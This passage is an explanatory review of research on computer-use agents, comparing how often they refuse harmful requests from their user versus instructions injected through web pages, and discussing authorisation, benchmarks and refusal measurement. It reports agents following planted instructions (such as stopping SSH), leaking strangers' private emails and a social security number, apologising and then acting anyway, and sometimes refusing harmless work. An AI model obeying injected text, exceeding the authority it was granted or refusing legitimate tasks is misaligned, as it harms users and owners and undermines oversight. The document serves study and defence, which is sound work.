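# Whether computer-use agents that refuse direct harmful requests also refuse injected ones

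## Direct requests, injected instructions and refusals

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard actions, and often shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). People use these agents to fill in forms, install software and deal with email. The agents can also wipe a disk or switch off a firewall, so developers train the underlying models to refuse certain requests. Anyone who can post a comment, send an email or edit a shared document may get text in front of an agent that is working for someone else, and agents sometimes act on that text. Whether an agent that refuses harmful requests from its user also refuses them from a stranger has to be tested, and the test needs a careful definition of refusal.

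### The agent loop

The model acts on the machine only through a program on the developer's side, which sends it the user's instruction and a list of actions it may request. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the sample instruction is to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Claude replies with a request in a fixed format, such as to take a screenshot or click at given coordinates. The program carries out the request, usually inside an isolated virtual machine or container, and returns the result as a screenshot or a line of text. Claude reasons about the result and requests the next action. The loop ends when a reply contains no requests or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

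OpenAI and Microsoft document the same loop. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes short scripts to control the mouse and keyboard, so one round can include many clicks. The model still receives the screen as input.

At each round the model works from a single running record, its context, which holds the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's request, the model's own earlier actions and whatever the screen has shown so far. In Anthropic's interface, a screenshot is returned inside a message whose role is "user", in a block labelled as a tool result. That label separates the user's words from the words on a web page, but no label within the screenshot separates a stranger's comment from the page's legitimate content, because both are pixels in the same image. The model has to rely on its training to distinguish text it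 should obey from text it should only read, and it doesn't always get this right. Anthropic warns developers that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. OpenAI writes, "Page content can influence the model."

### One operation, asked for in two ways

Many Linux machines run a background service called SSH, which lets people log in over a network. A single command run with administrator rights stops it. Nobody can then open a new SSH session, and if the machine is in a data centre, its owner may have no other way to access it.

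Suppose the user tells the agent to stop the remote login service. This is a direct request, because the instruction comes in the user's own message and is the whole task. The agent might comply, ask whether the user is sure, or decline. Complying would often be fine, since a laptop that nobody logs in to remotely is safer with the service off.

Suppose a user wants a small software package and points the agent to a forum post with instructions. The agent opens the forum and takes a screenshot. Someone has left a comment under the post claiming that the package will not install unless the SSH service is stopped first, followed by the real installation steps. The comment contains an injected instruction, meaning one that a third party has placed in content the agent reads while doing the user's task. Researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. The example is lightly adapted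 from *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), whose benchmark, RTC-Bench, pairs each of nine everyday tasks with each of 24 harmful goals, including stopping SSH.

The command is the same in both versions, but the versions differ in who wrote the words, how they reached the model, whether the operation is the task or a supposed step in it, and how far into the run the agent is. In the forum version, nobody with authority over the machine has asked for the service to be stopped, which is a reason to decline even if stopping it would be harmless. The user may not notice a successful attack for some time. When Liao and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's Operator agent end to end on 50 cases each, both agents completed the user's own task in every case where the attack succeeded.

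### Refusal training and the first injections

After its initial training, a language model continues text, whether or not it is harmful. In post-training, developers show the model examples of the replies they want and reward the replies that human raters or other models rate higher. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and over many updates the model becomes likely to refuse similar requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, states that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's "constitution", a published account of how Claude should act.

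Training makes the model tend to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't block particular operations, and no component of the model inspects the command that stops SSH before it is sent. If the training examples mostly show a user asking for something harmful in plain words, the tendency could well be weaker when the same operation appears as the first step of an installation guide. Developers know this and train against injection separately. Anthropic also runs classifiers, smaller models that scan each screenshot and, when they find a suspicious instruction, steer Claude to check whether it really came from the user.

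Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the problem in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, prompt injection had mostly meant a user attacking the chatbot they were using. Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in a web page that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, was reading for a user, and the assistant followed them. They got similar results by hiding instructions in emails read by a mock assistant they had built on GPT-4. They argued that fetching outside text makes the distinction between data and instructions less clear.

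They also noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak (text designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions), but complied when the jailbreak arrived through a page. This is close to the present question and suggestive, but I would not rely on it.

 

Greshake and colleagues report this as an observation, without counts, and a filter around the product appears to have ended the session. A filter that checks only the chat box would produce the same result even if the model treated direct requests and injected instructions alike.

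### What "did not do it" can hide

In the forum comment example, the SSH service could still be up at the end of the run for several quite different reasons.

The agent may have refused, meaning that it explicitly declined the operation. It may have recognised the comment as an injected instruction and said so in its reasoning or reply. Refusal and recognition usually occur together, but an agent can do one without the other. It might decline because stopping SSH looks risky, without noticing that a stranger proposed it, or it might remark that the comment looks planted and then stop SSH anyway.

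The attack may also have failed without the agent refusing it. The agent may have overlooked the comment, got lost on the forum and never opened the right post, or tried to stop the service and got the command wrong. A check outside the model may also have stopped the attack. Microsoft scans screenshots for malicious instructions, and if such a scan halts the run, the product has protected the user without the model refusing anything.

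Liao and colleagues sorted their start-to-finish runs by hand in roughly this way. The table gives the number of cases for four set-ups. Operator normally pauses for the user's approval at critical steps and when its safety check detects an injection. "Without checks" simulates an inattentive user who approves everything.

| Outcome | Operator | Operator without checks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
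|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the harmful operation | 5 | 21 | 38 | 25 |
| Said it had detected the injection and avoided the operation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Ignored the injected text | 6 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Never reached the injected text | 4 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Tried and failed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Halted by a permission or safety check | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cases | 50 | 50 | 46 | 50 |

Without its checks, Operator did not complete the harmful operation in 29 of 50 cases, but it never said in those 29 that it had detected anything. These are older models, and the pattern for Opus 4.6 is already very different from that for Opus 4.5. Still, the problem of how to count cases like these 29 is the same for any agent.

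The row for ignored text is hard to interpret. An agent may have behaved well by reading the comment, judging it irrelevant and silently carrying on, or it may have been lucky and never registered the comment. The two runs can look the same from the outside, so neither counts as a refusal here.

### Why the rates do not add up to 100%

The figure that most injection studies lead with is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent completes the harmful operation. Many also give an attempt rate, the share in which it starts on the operation, whether or not it finishes. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, a benchmark of instructions that are visible on the screen, write the two as

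attempt rate = N(attempted) / N, and success rate = N(successful) / N,

where N is the number of attack cases. Every success is also an attempt, so the attempt rate can never be the lower of the two. The distance between them measures failure to finish, and it can be large. In the main RTC-Bench test GPT-4o attempted the harmful goal in 92% of cases and achieved it in 66%. A more capable model with the same inclinations would have scored worse.

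If each case has exactly one outcome, then

attack success rate + refusal rate = 100% − (failed attempts + overlooked + never reached + halted from outside).

The two rates therefore sum to 100% only when everything in the brackets is zero. This is true of Opus 4.6 in the table if its 25 detections count as refusals. For Operator without checks, the rates are 42% and 0%, which leaves 58% of cases unaccounted for, so subtracting the success rate from 100% would overstate the agent's resistance.

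The same thing happens in VPI-Bench. On a replica of the travel site Booking.com, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the malicious task in 59.4% of cases and completed it in 36.7%. It did not complete the task in the other 63.3%, but Cao and colleagues found that it explicitly recognized the attack in only 16.7%. In about 24% of cases, it neither attempted the task nor objected.

Repeated runs can also push the sum of the success and refusal rates above 100%. In that main test, Liao and colleagues ran every case three times and counted an attack as successful if any of the three runs succeeded. A case with one success and two refusals therefore counts as a success, although two thirds of its runs were refusals. For Operator without checks, the success rate is 31% if one success in three runs is enough and 6% if all three must succeed. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6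 that, in a graphical interface without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A refusal rate per run is not comparable with a success rate over 200 attempts.

### A conditional question

With the outcomes separated, the question can take a more exact form. Among the operations that an agent refuses when its user asks directly, what share does it also decline when somebody injects them? If D is the set of operations it refuses as direct requests and J the set it refuses as injected instructions, the quantity of interest is

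|D ∩ J| / |D|,

the number of operations in both sets divided by the number in D.

The condition separates two failures. If an agent stops SSH for any user who asks, and also stops it because of a forum comment, it has failed to check who was asking. That failure is serious, but the agent never refused the direct request, so the case can't show whether refusals carry over from direct requests to injected ones. Only operations in D can show this.

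An agent's refusal rates for direct and injected requests don't show whether it refuses the same operations in both cases. Suppose an agent refuses 50 of 100 operations when the user requests them and 50 of the same 100 when the instructions are injected through a web page. The refusal gap, meaning the difference between the two rates, is zero. But the two sets of 50 may be identical or may not overlap at all, so the share of direct refusals that carries over to injected requests could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

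Developers tend to use different tasks to test how agents respond to direct harmful requests and to injected ones. In its 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of 112 malicious computer-use tasks, which cover surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. It evaluates prompt injection separately, so subtracting one result from the other would not give a meaningful number.

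Answering the question requires a paired test. The experimenter chooses one operation, one agent and one machine state, has the user ask for the operation, and records whether the agent refuses. The experimenter then resets the machine, gives the agent an innocent task, plants an instruction to perform the same operation in something the agent will read, and records the outcome again. Because an agent's behavior varies from run to run, the experimenter repeats each half several times and scores every run by the same rule.

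Runs in which the agent never saw the injected text need to be counted separately, because they contain no decision to score. In their main test, Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by starting the agent on the page that held the injection. On the 50 cases in the table, attacks on Operator without checks succeeded 94% of the time from that starting point, against 42% when it had to find the page itself. Some of that drop may reflect selection, as the 50 were cases in which attacks had already succeeded most often. Even so, an agent that fails to find the injected page can appear cautious if nobody checks what it saw.

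## Operations harmful in themselves and operations the user never authorised

Some operations, such as writing malware that attacks a hospital, are wrong whoever asks for them. Others, such as deleting someone's folder, are wrong only if the person entitled to decide has not agreed to them. Results from a paired test that mixes the two kinds will be hard to interpret, because a refusal means something different for each.

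A rough way to sort these operations is to ask whether each would still be wrong if the owner of the machine and the data, knowing exactly what it would do, openly asked for it. Those that would still be wrong are harmful in themselves. The rest are permission-dependent, and their injected versions are wrong only because nobody authorised them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the authority of a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, never supersedes the law, so a company's owner can't make it acceptable to wipe the accounts before an audit.

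Training on harmful requests paired with refusals can carry over to injected instructions only where the operation is harmful in itself. A model that has learned not to write ransomware has just as much reason to refuse when the instruction comes from a web page. But developers want the agent to delete folders for their owner, so it learns no refusal of folder deletion that could carry over. A well-behaved agent therefore has few permission-dependent operations in D, the set it refuses as direct requests.

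Siu, He and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in terms of access control in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*. Checking who gave a command can't stop a user who asks for a bioweapon, because the request does come from the user. An injected instruction to delete a file can get past a check on wording, because the same words would be fine coming from the file's owner.

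One author went through all 45 injection tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo (office, banking, travel and chat tools) and WASP (web agents on GitLab and Reddit), and was able to invent an ordinary situation for each in which a user would want the same action. For instance, a tenant might redirect a recurring payment after a billing change. A few of the scenarios are strained. Moving $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 might be a down payment split to stay under a daily limit, but a bank could reasonably ask questions. The scenarios are also one person's work. Even so, most of the 45 tasks are mundane, and success on them is weak evidence of whether an agent would help with something harmful in itself.

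### Deletions, code and settings

File deletion, code execution and settings changes all turn out to be mostly permission-dependent, though each has cases that no permission would excuse.

| Operation | Legitimate as a direct request | An attack when injected | Wrong whoever asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion | The user asks the agent to delete a folder of old drafts | A document that the agent is summarising tells it to delete the folder | Destroying records that a court has ordered the user to keep |
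| Code execution | A developer asks the agent to run the installer of a package she has chosen | A forum comment tells the agent to fetch and run a stranger's program | Writing malware and releasing it on other people's machines |
| Settings change | A project's owner asks the agent to give a new technical lead full rights | A comment on the project page tells the agent to give an outsider those rights | Disabling the alarms on a machine that the user has broken into |

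Running code is the hardest operation to classify as harmful in itself or only unauthorised, because a single command can do almost anything. Even hostile code has legitimate uses, as when a security analyst wants an agent to run a malware sample in an isolated virtual machine. Deleting system files can also be legitimate, since people wipe laptops before selling them.

Agents sometimes refuse permission-dependent operations even when the user requests them directly, so D will contain some of them. An experimenter who uses these operations needs to know why the agent refused. If it objected to the irreversible damage, the same objection applies to the injected version. If it wanted proof of permission, it has a stronger reason to refuse the injected version, and complying would be an odd lapse.

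### Authority used and authority granted

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives the fullest argument for treating permission-dependent harm separately. Li and Zhao argue that a chatbot does harm through its text, so the harm depends only on the output. Disinformation, for example, is equally harmful whoever requested it. A model can therefore be trained on outputs labelled harmful or harmless, and withholding the text prevents the harm.

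An action is different. Write auth(a) for the authority that an action a exercises and A for the authority that the user granted. The action oversteps when

auth(a) ⊄ A,

that is, when it uses some authority outside the grant. If a user asks the agent to clear out a downloads folder, A covers deletions in that folder, and a command that clears the whole home directory oversteps. The command itself doesn't reveal this, because another user might have asked for exactly that. Li and Zhao add provenance as a second source of harm: the action may carry out an instruction that came from a web page when the user had asked for something else.

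The target property, action alignment, has three conditions. The action must accomplish what the user intended, stay within A, and be free of adversarial control. A score based on refusing and complying doesn't measure the second condition. Suppose two agents complete a harmless filing task, one with a tool limited to a single folder and the other with a tool that can reach the whole account. Both get full marks because they complied with a benign request. Refusal is also a poor remedy here, since the agent should usually do the task with less authority, and refusing leaves it undone.

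This part of the argument is convincing. Zhang and Jiang (2026) make the same point about classifiers in *Owner-Harm*. Forwarding an email to an outside address is harmful only if the owner doesn't trust that address, so a classifier given only the action must get either the trusted or the untrusted case wrong.

Zhang and Jiang's measurements, however, suggest that this distinction should not be taken too far. A safety filter they built caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a benchmark of mostly criminal requests, but only 4 of AgentDojo's 27 injection tasks. A plain language model used as the classifier caught 62.7% of the AgentHarm scenarios and 59.3% of the AgentDojo tasks, so most of the filter's gap came from its hand-written rules. When they withheld context from the language model, a gap between the two benchmarks appeared there too. These results come from external checks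 rather than an agent's own refusals, but they suggest that a model can judge permission-dependent harm about as well as other harm when it has the surrounding facts.

### Whether training can teach the difference

Li and Zhao draw a much stronger conclusion, that action safety "cannot be installed in weights". They argue that because A and provenance are missing from what the model reads, training can only teach it surface features that happen to accompany attacks. They want a separate program to hold the list of granted permissions and to allow, narrow or escalate each action. They make two falsifiable claims: that safety training can make a model less safe, and that no training on inputs and outputs can install action safety.

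For the first claim they rely on a request to delete a user account "as part of QA testing", which the undefended model refused but a version trained against injection carried out. The case comes from their own earlier experiments in *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), which tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind current computer-use agents. The 78% they quote for such attacks is the defended model's compliance rate across the whole category of social engineering, where the undefended model also complied 22% of the time.

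The test set was also biased against the defended models. Li and Zhao chose 160 of its 289 attacks because undefended models had refused them and defended ones had complied. They acknowledge that the set shows which kinds of failure occur but can't be used to estimate overall performance. The results show that defence training can make a model comply with particular attacks it would otherwise refuse, but not whether it makes the model less safe on a fair sample of attacks. On another model family, the same defence raised detection slightly, from 12.8% to 18.0%.

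The account-deletion case is also hard to reconcile with the second claim. The undefended model, an ordinary one with 8 billion parameters, declined because it had no verification that the test environment was authorised or that the requester had permission to delete accounts. This reasoning about authorisation came from the model's weights, without a separate permission list.

The premise is too strong, because the model has some evidence of what the user authorised. Its input includes the user's instruction, which states what the user has granted, and often shows whether text came from the user or from a tool. This evidence is incomplete and an attacker can fake some of it, but later models recognise many injections.

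The best support for this reply comes from *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put permission labels for the user and each tool in the system message. They then fine-tuned three small models to write down, before acting, which permission the tool requires, which the user holds, and whether the two match. The models refused nearly every time when the labels didn't match, and chose the right phone action in about 95% of cases when they did. In a separate test on one of the models, forcing a false mismatch into the written reasoning raised refusals from 0% to 100%, so the decision depended on the comparison.

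That shows that weights can learn to compare authority used with authority granted, but not that they can work out what was granted. Li and colleagues supplied trustworthy labels, whereas someone who tells an agent to "sort out my inbox" supplies none. An agent also can't tell from a label for the user's permissions whether the user or a web page wrote a given instruction.

Text can also be labelled by where it came from. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama defended against prompt injection, has a separate message role for untrusted text. In single-turn tests, Li and Zhao found that putting attacks in that role raised detection from 68.0% to 79.6%. They object that the developer must already know which text is hostile. This seems mistaken for agents, because the program that runs the agent can mark everything a tool returns as untrusted.

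Their more serious evidence is that the same model gave no warnings across 97 agent tasks with tool results marked this way, although about a quarter of the tasks contained attack-like phrases. But the model completed 89.7% of the tasks, and one that had correctly ignored the phrases would have produced the same results.

The impossibility claim therefore does not hold, but there is still a practical case for an outside check, because a trained model can base its decision only on the evidence in its context, and an attacker may have written part of that context. Siu and colleagues take this more moderate position and treat training and authorisation checks as complementary.

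### What agents did for strangers

If agents refuse mainly when a request is plainly harmful, we would expect them to carry out harmless-looking requests from people who have no right to make them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a model memory, email, chat and a command line. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents.

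In the case study on non-owners, people without any authority over the agents asked them to run shell commands, list directories, create and transfer files, and hand over email. The agents complied with most requests, even those that had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was short and asked for a table of recent messages. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine emails that were also unrelated to him. The agents refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious, such as one to transfer their own configuration files.

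These strangers spoke to the agents openly, so their messages were not injected instructions in the sense used here. The messages are useful evidence because they were not disguised as part of a task and mainly lacked authorisation.

Two other cases in the study support the same conclusion. An agent called Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number in an email, then disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email. Both requests sought the same data without permission and differed only in how obvious their wording made the harm. Another agent refused to forge an email's sender address, and kept refusing when the researcher called it an experiment or a harmless exercise.

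Visible harm doesn't explain some of the agents' behaviour. An agent called Doug refused a stranger's harmless request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process. Doug also refused to move a file for a researcher, saying that the researcher seemed to be probing the system step by step. Mira, which had the same owner and underlying model, moved the file. The agents did take into account who was asking, but inconsistently.

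Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. They recorded only some of the attempts that failed, so "most" describes the requests they made and is not a compliance rate. No owner made the same requests for comparison. Replying to other people's email was also part of the agents' job, so the owners may have wanted them to give strangers some help.

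*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 600 computer tasks whose harm appears only when the agent combines facts from different screens, such as booking a 40 °C hot tub for a pregnant client whose record advises against water above 38 °C. General-purpose open-weight and flagship models, among them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's request stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. Claude and GPT models stayed at or below 3.6% even without that sentence, although several of these set-ups also left much of the harmless work undone. Making the harm explicit helps, but the sentence came from the user, so its source may account for part of the effect.

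Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found much less difference. They looked for actions the user had not authorised, such as posting on a forum from the user's account when asked only to consult the forum. Current models took such actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In 91 pairs of tasks, the researchers varied whether the unauthorised action would directly harm safety or privacy. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could easily be chance. If agents held back mainly because of harm, removing it should have had a larger effect.

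The result is weaker evidence about refusals because Zhang and colleagues counted actions taken, so an agent that refused an instruction looks the same as one that overlooked it. Their harm label also records whether damage would follow, not whether the request makes the damage obvious. Both of Jarvis's answers about the social security number would count as harmful under that label.

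## How often agents refuse when the user asks directly

To judge whether a planted comment caused an agent's harmful action, one needs to know how often the agent would have done the same thing if its user had asked directly. Several agents in published tests nearly always complied with direct harmful requests. Even models that reliably refuse in chat tend to comply more often when they run as agents.

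### Plain requests with full access to the machine

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 52 harmful computer tasks as plain requests, without trying to trick them. The tasks, from their CUAHarm benchmark, include disabling the firewall, adding a hidden backdoor account with administrator rights, collecting private keys and wiping the system logs. Each run starts from a saved snapshot of an isolated Linux machine. The agent types commands into a terminal and reads the output, for up to 15 steps.

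A script then checks the machine's final state, for example whether the firewall is inactive, so a run counts as a success only if the harm happened inside the sandbox. A run counts as a refusal if the agent explicitly rejected the task and left it undone. Tian and colleagues ran each task once per model, then repeated the test with agents that worked from screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard.

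| Model | Completed, terminal | Refused, terminal | Completed, screen | Refused, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 55.8% | 21.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 28.9% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% | 30.8% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.9% | 36.5% | 17.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% | 0.0% |
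| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 80.8% | 1.9% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 9.6% | 17.3% | 23.1% |

GPT-5 refused most often at the terminal and still completed 42.3% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused one task out of 52.

The agents completed far fewer harmful tasks through the screen than at the terminal, though they refused about as often. Averaged over the nine models, completion fell from 65% to 28%, while refusal rose only from 23% to 25%. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet completed nothing through the screen, yet both refused less often than they had at the terminal. Many agents failed because they couldn't navigate the interface. When asked to disable the firewall, some opened a web browser or an office program and couldn't get out of it.

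Refusals did prevent some harm in terminal tasks. Tian and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet versions of the tasks with the same structure and difficulty but no malicious purpose. Its refusal rate dropped from 30.8% to zero and its completion rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%, so it could have done many of the tasks it had refused.

Not every completed task is a lapse, though, because most of the operations are acceptable if the user has permission. The system message gave the agent the administrator password for "my computer" and urged it not to give up easily. Someone who holds that password may well be entitled to list the private keys on the machine. Some requests, including the firewall task, removed the doubt by stating a bad purpose. The completion rates therefore overstate how badly the agents behaved, but they are still a fair measure of how rarely the agents refused.

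Newer agents differ widely in how often they refuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

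At the other end, *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) covers agents that operate phones. Four open-source models, including AutoGLM-Phone and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, never refused a misuse task in any of six categories. Most of the commercial agents reacted mainly to overtly malicious tasks, such as threats, and rarely to tasks whose harm lay behind an ordinary-looking action. (The 100% attempt rates for most open models in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) are not comparable, because the users' instructions there were harmless.)

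### The same models in chat

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) provided early evidence that models with low refusal rates as browser agents often refuse harmful requests in chat. Its test set, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent, each with a matching chat version. In one pair, the chat user asks for an email that would persuade somebody to reveal a social security number, and the browser version asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. Kumar and colleagues built 40 imitation websites so that the agents could carry out most of the tasks without hurting anyone.

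GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful behaviours in chat and 74% as a browser agent, and GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% as an agent. Kumar and colleagues call these percentages attack success rates, but they counted every attempt, whether or not the agent finished. Claude 3 Opus attempted 11% as an agent and Llama 3.1 405B attempted 10%, so even among models from 2024, putting a model in a browser did not always undo its refusal training.

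In some logs, the agent apologised and said it could not help, sometimes several times in a row, then clicked the next button and carried out the harmful act anyway. In a chat, the apology would have been the whole reply, but in these runs the program around the model continued after it, which gave the model another chance to comply.

Tian and colleagues made a similar comparison with a separate set of 52 common malicious prompts, such as requests for fake news or drug recipes. They did not test the chatbots on the firewall and backdoor tasks. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 94.2% in chat to 69.2% as a terminal agent, Claude 4 Sonnet's from 96.2% to 78.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 86.5% to 55.8%. GPT-5's fell by only about four points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 71.2% in chat to 82.7% as an agent.

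That last result is a reason to treat all of these comparisons with care. For the chat half, Tian and colleagues list the companies' public chat sites, such as chatgpt.com and claude.ai, which may add their own instructions and filters. Some of the difference may therefore come from the product around the model rather than from tool access.

Anthropic has seen the same pattern in its own tests. According to The Decoder, the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes kinds of misuse in graphical interfaces that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, and concludes that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in those interfaces. Opus 4.5 gave similar results. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both models had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts toward chemical weapon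 development. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate these findings, so they are good evidence that the gap between chat and computer use had not closed by early 2026.

### Adding the parts of an agent one at a time

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which differences between a chatbot and a web agent affect refusal. They started with GPT-4o as a chatbot and added the parts of a web agent in turn. For each set-up, they ran ten harmful requests three times each, 30 runs in total, and counted a run as a clear denial if the model declined and stopped.

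| Set-up | Clear denials | Of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% | 30 |
| User's goal also placed in the system message | 93.3% | 28 |
| Model also produces its actions step by step | 73.3% | 22 |
| Full agent, with web pages and a record of past actions | 53.3% | 16 |

The study's main figure, a 46.6% "jailbreak rate", is the share of runs without a refusal. The full agent completed the harmful task in 33.3% of runs.

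Each run accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so the two denials lost by moving the goal into the system message could easily be chance. The fall from 30 to 16 is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from only one model and ten requests. The parts also interact, since giving the model a list of actions and having it work step by step changed nothing when the goal stayed out of the system message. On real websites clear denials fell to 10%, but the agent completed only one harmful task in 30 runs, probably because real pages were too complicated for it. Measuring only completed harm would have made the agent look safer there.

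Chiang and colleagues found that just describing the available actions had little effect on refusals. Kumar and colleagues had found much the same when they gave models dummy tools for things like sending email, without a browser. The models refused about as often as in chat. Putting a web page of roughly 25,000 tokens (word fragments) before the request also made no difference, except for Gemini. These results suggest that tool access affects refusals only in combination with the rest of the agent, but a larger study from September 2026 contradicts that.

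### Five versions of the same request

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, took harmful requests from AgentHarm and put each of them to eight open-weight models in five ways. The text of the request stayed the same. They varied the system message, the tools on offer and a short directive at the end:

- **Chat.** The model has no tools and the directive asks for an answer in ordinary prose.
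- **Agent framing.** The system message describes an autonomous assistant that acts through tools, but no tools are listed.
- **Tools visible.** The model sees seven general tools and the specific functions that the harmful task needs. The directive still asks for prose.
- **Tools visible, calls encouraged.** The system message now also tells the model to issue tool calls where it can, although the directive asks for prose.
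- **Tool action.** The directive tells the model to carry out the request by calling the tools.

The researchers wrote three wordings of each directive and sampled eight replies to each wording, so the results do not depend on a single wording. The table gives the refusal rates.

| Model | Chat | Agent framing | Tools visible | Tools visible, calls encouraged | Tool action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
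| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

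Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refuse harmful requests at similar rates in chat (94.1% and 93.5%) but at very different rates when directed to act as agents, so testing them only in chat would miss the difference. Telling them that they are agents changes almost nothing. Adding the tools to the prompt lowers Llama's rate by 41 points and Gemma's by 7, even though both are still told to answer in writing. Encouraging tool calls in the system message lowers the rates by another 16 and 2 points, and explicitly directing the models to act lowers them by another 30 and 7. Llama ends up refusing fewer than one request in ten, and Gemma more than three in four.

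Gemma's result is much better but still not reassuring. The share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 6.5% to 22.0%, and every model in the study showed the effect.

The figures for Llama-3.1-8B need qualification because the model refused more often when it worked through tasks over many turns. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on all of the harmful requests, including those that hint at which tool to use, which the main comparison left out. Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.6% of the time over many turns, compared with 7.5% in a single exchange on the same requests. For the other seven models, the two figures differed by seven points or less. Llama-3.1-8B also rarely completed the harmful tasks it attempted. Among the longer runs in which it called a harmful tool, it met all the criteria for the task in only 5.9%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma-4-12B.

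The scoring also differed, with another language model judging the chat replies, while in the tool conditions a program checked whether the agent called the function the harmful task needs. A reply that neither made the call nor declined could therefore have counted as a refusal, so the true refusal rates with tools may be even lower. Some of the caution in chat was also indiscriminate, since Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused roughly a third of AgentHarm's harmless requests in that condition.

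Visible tools mattered here but not in the two earlier experiments, possibly because the models differed. Chiang and colleagues used only GPT-4o, and Kumar and colleagues used mostly large commercial models. Another possible reason is that Rodríguez and colleagues supplied the exact functions needed for each crime. None of the three studies separates these explanations.

### Harm that the model registers but does not refuse

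A model with tools might refuse less often because it no longer detects that a request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and go ahead anyway. To tell which, Rodríguez and colleagues recorded the models' activations just before the first token of each reply. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

Let μ_H be the average of these activations over harmful requests and μ_B the average over harmless ones. The difference between them gives a direction, and the position of any new request x along that direction gives a harm reading:

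r = (μ_H − μ_B) / ‖μ_H − μ_B‖, h(x) = x · r.

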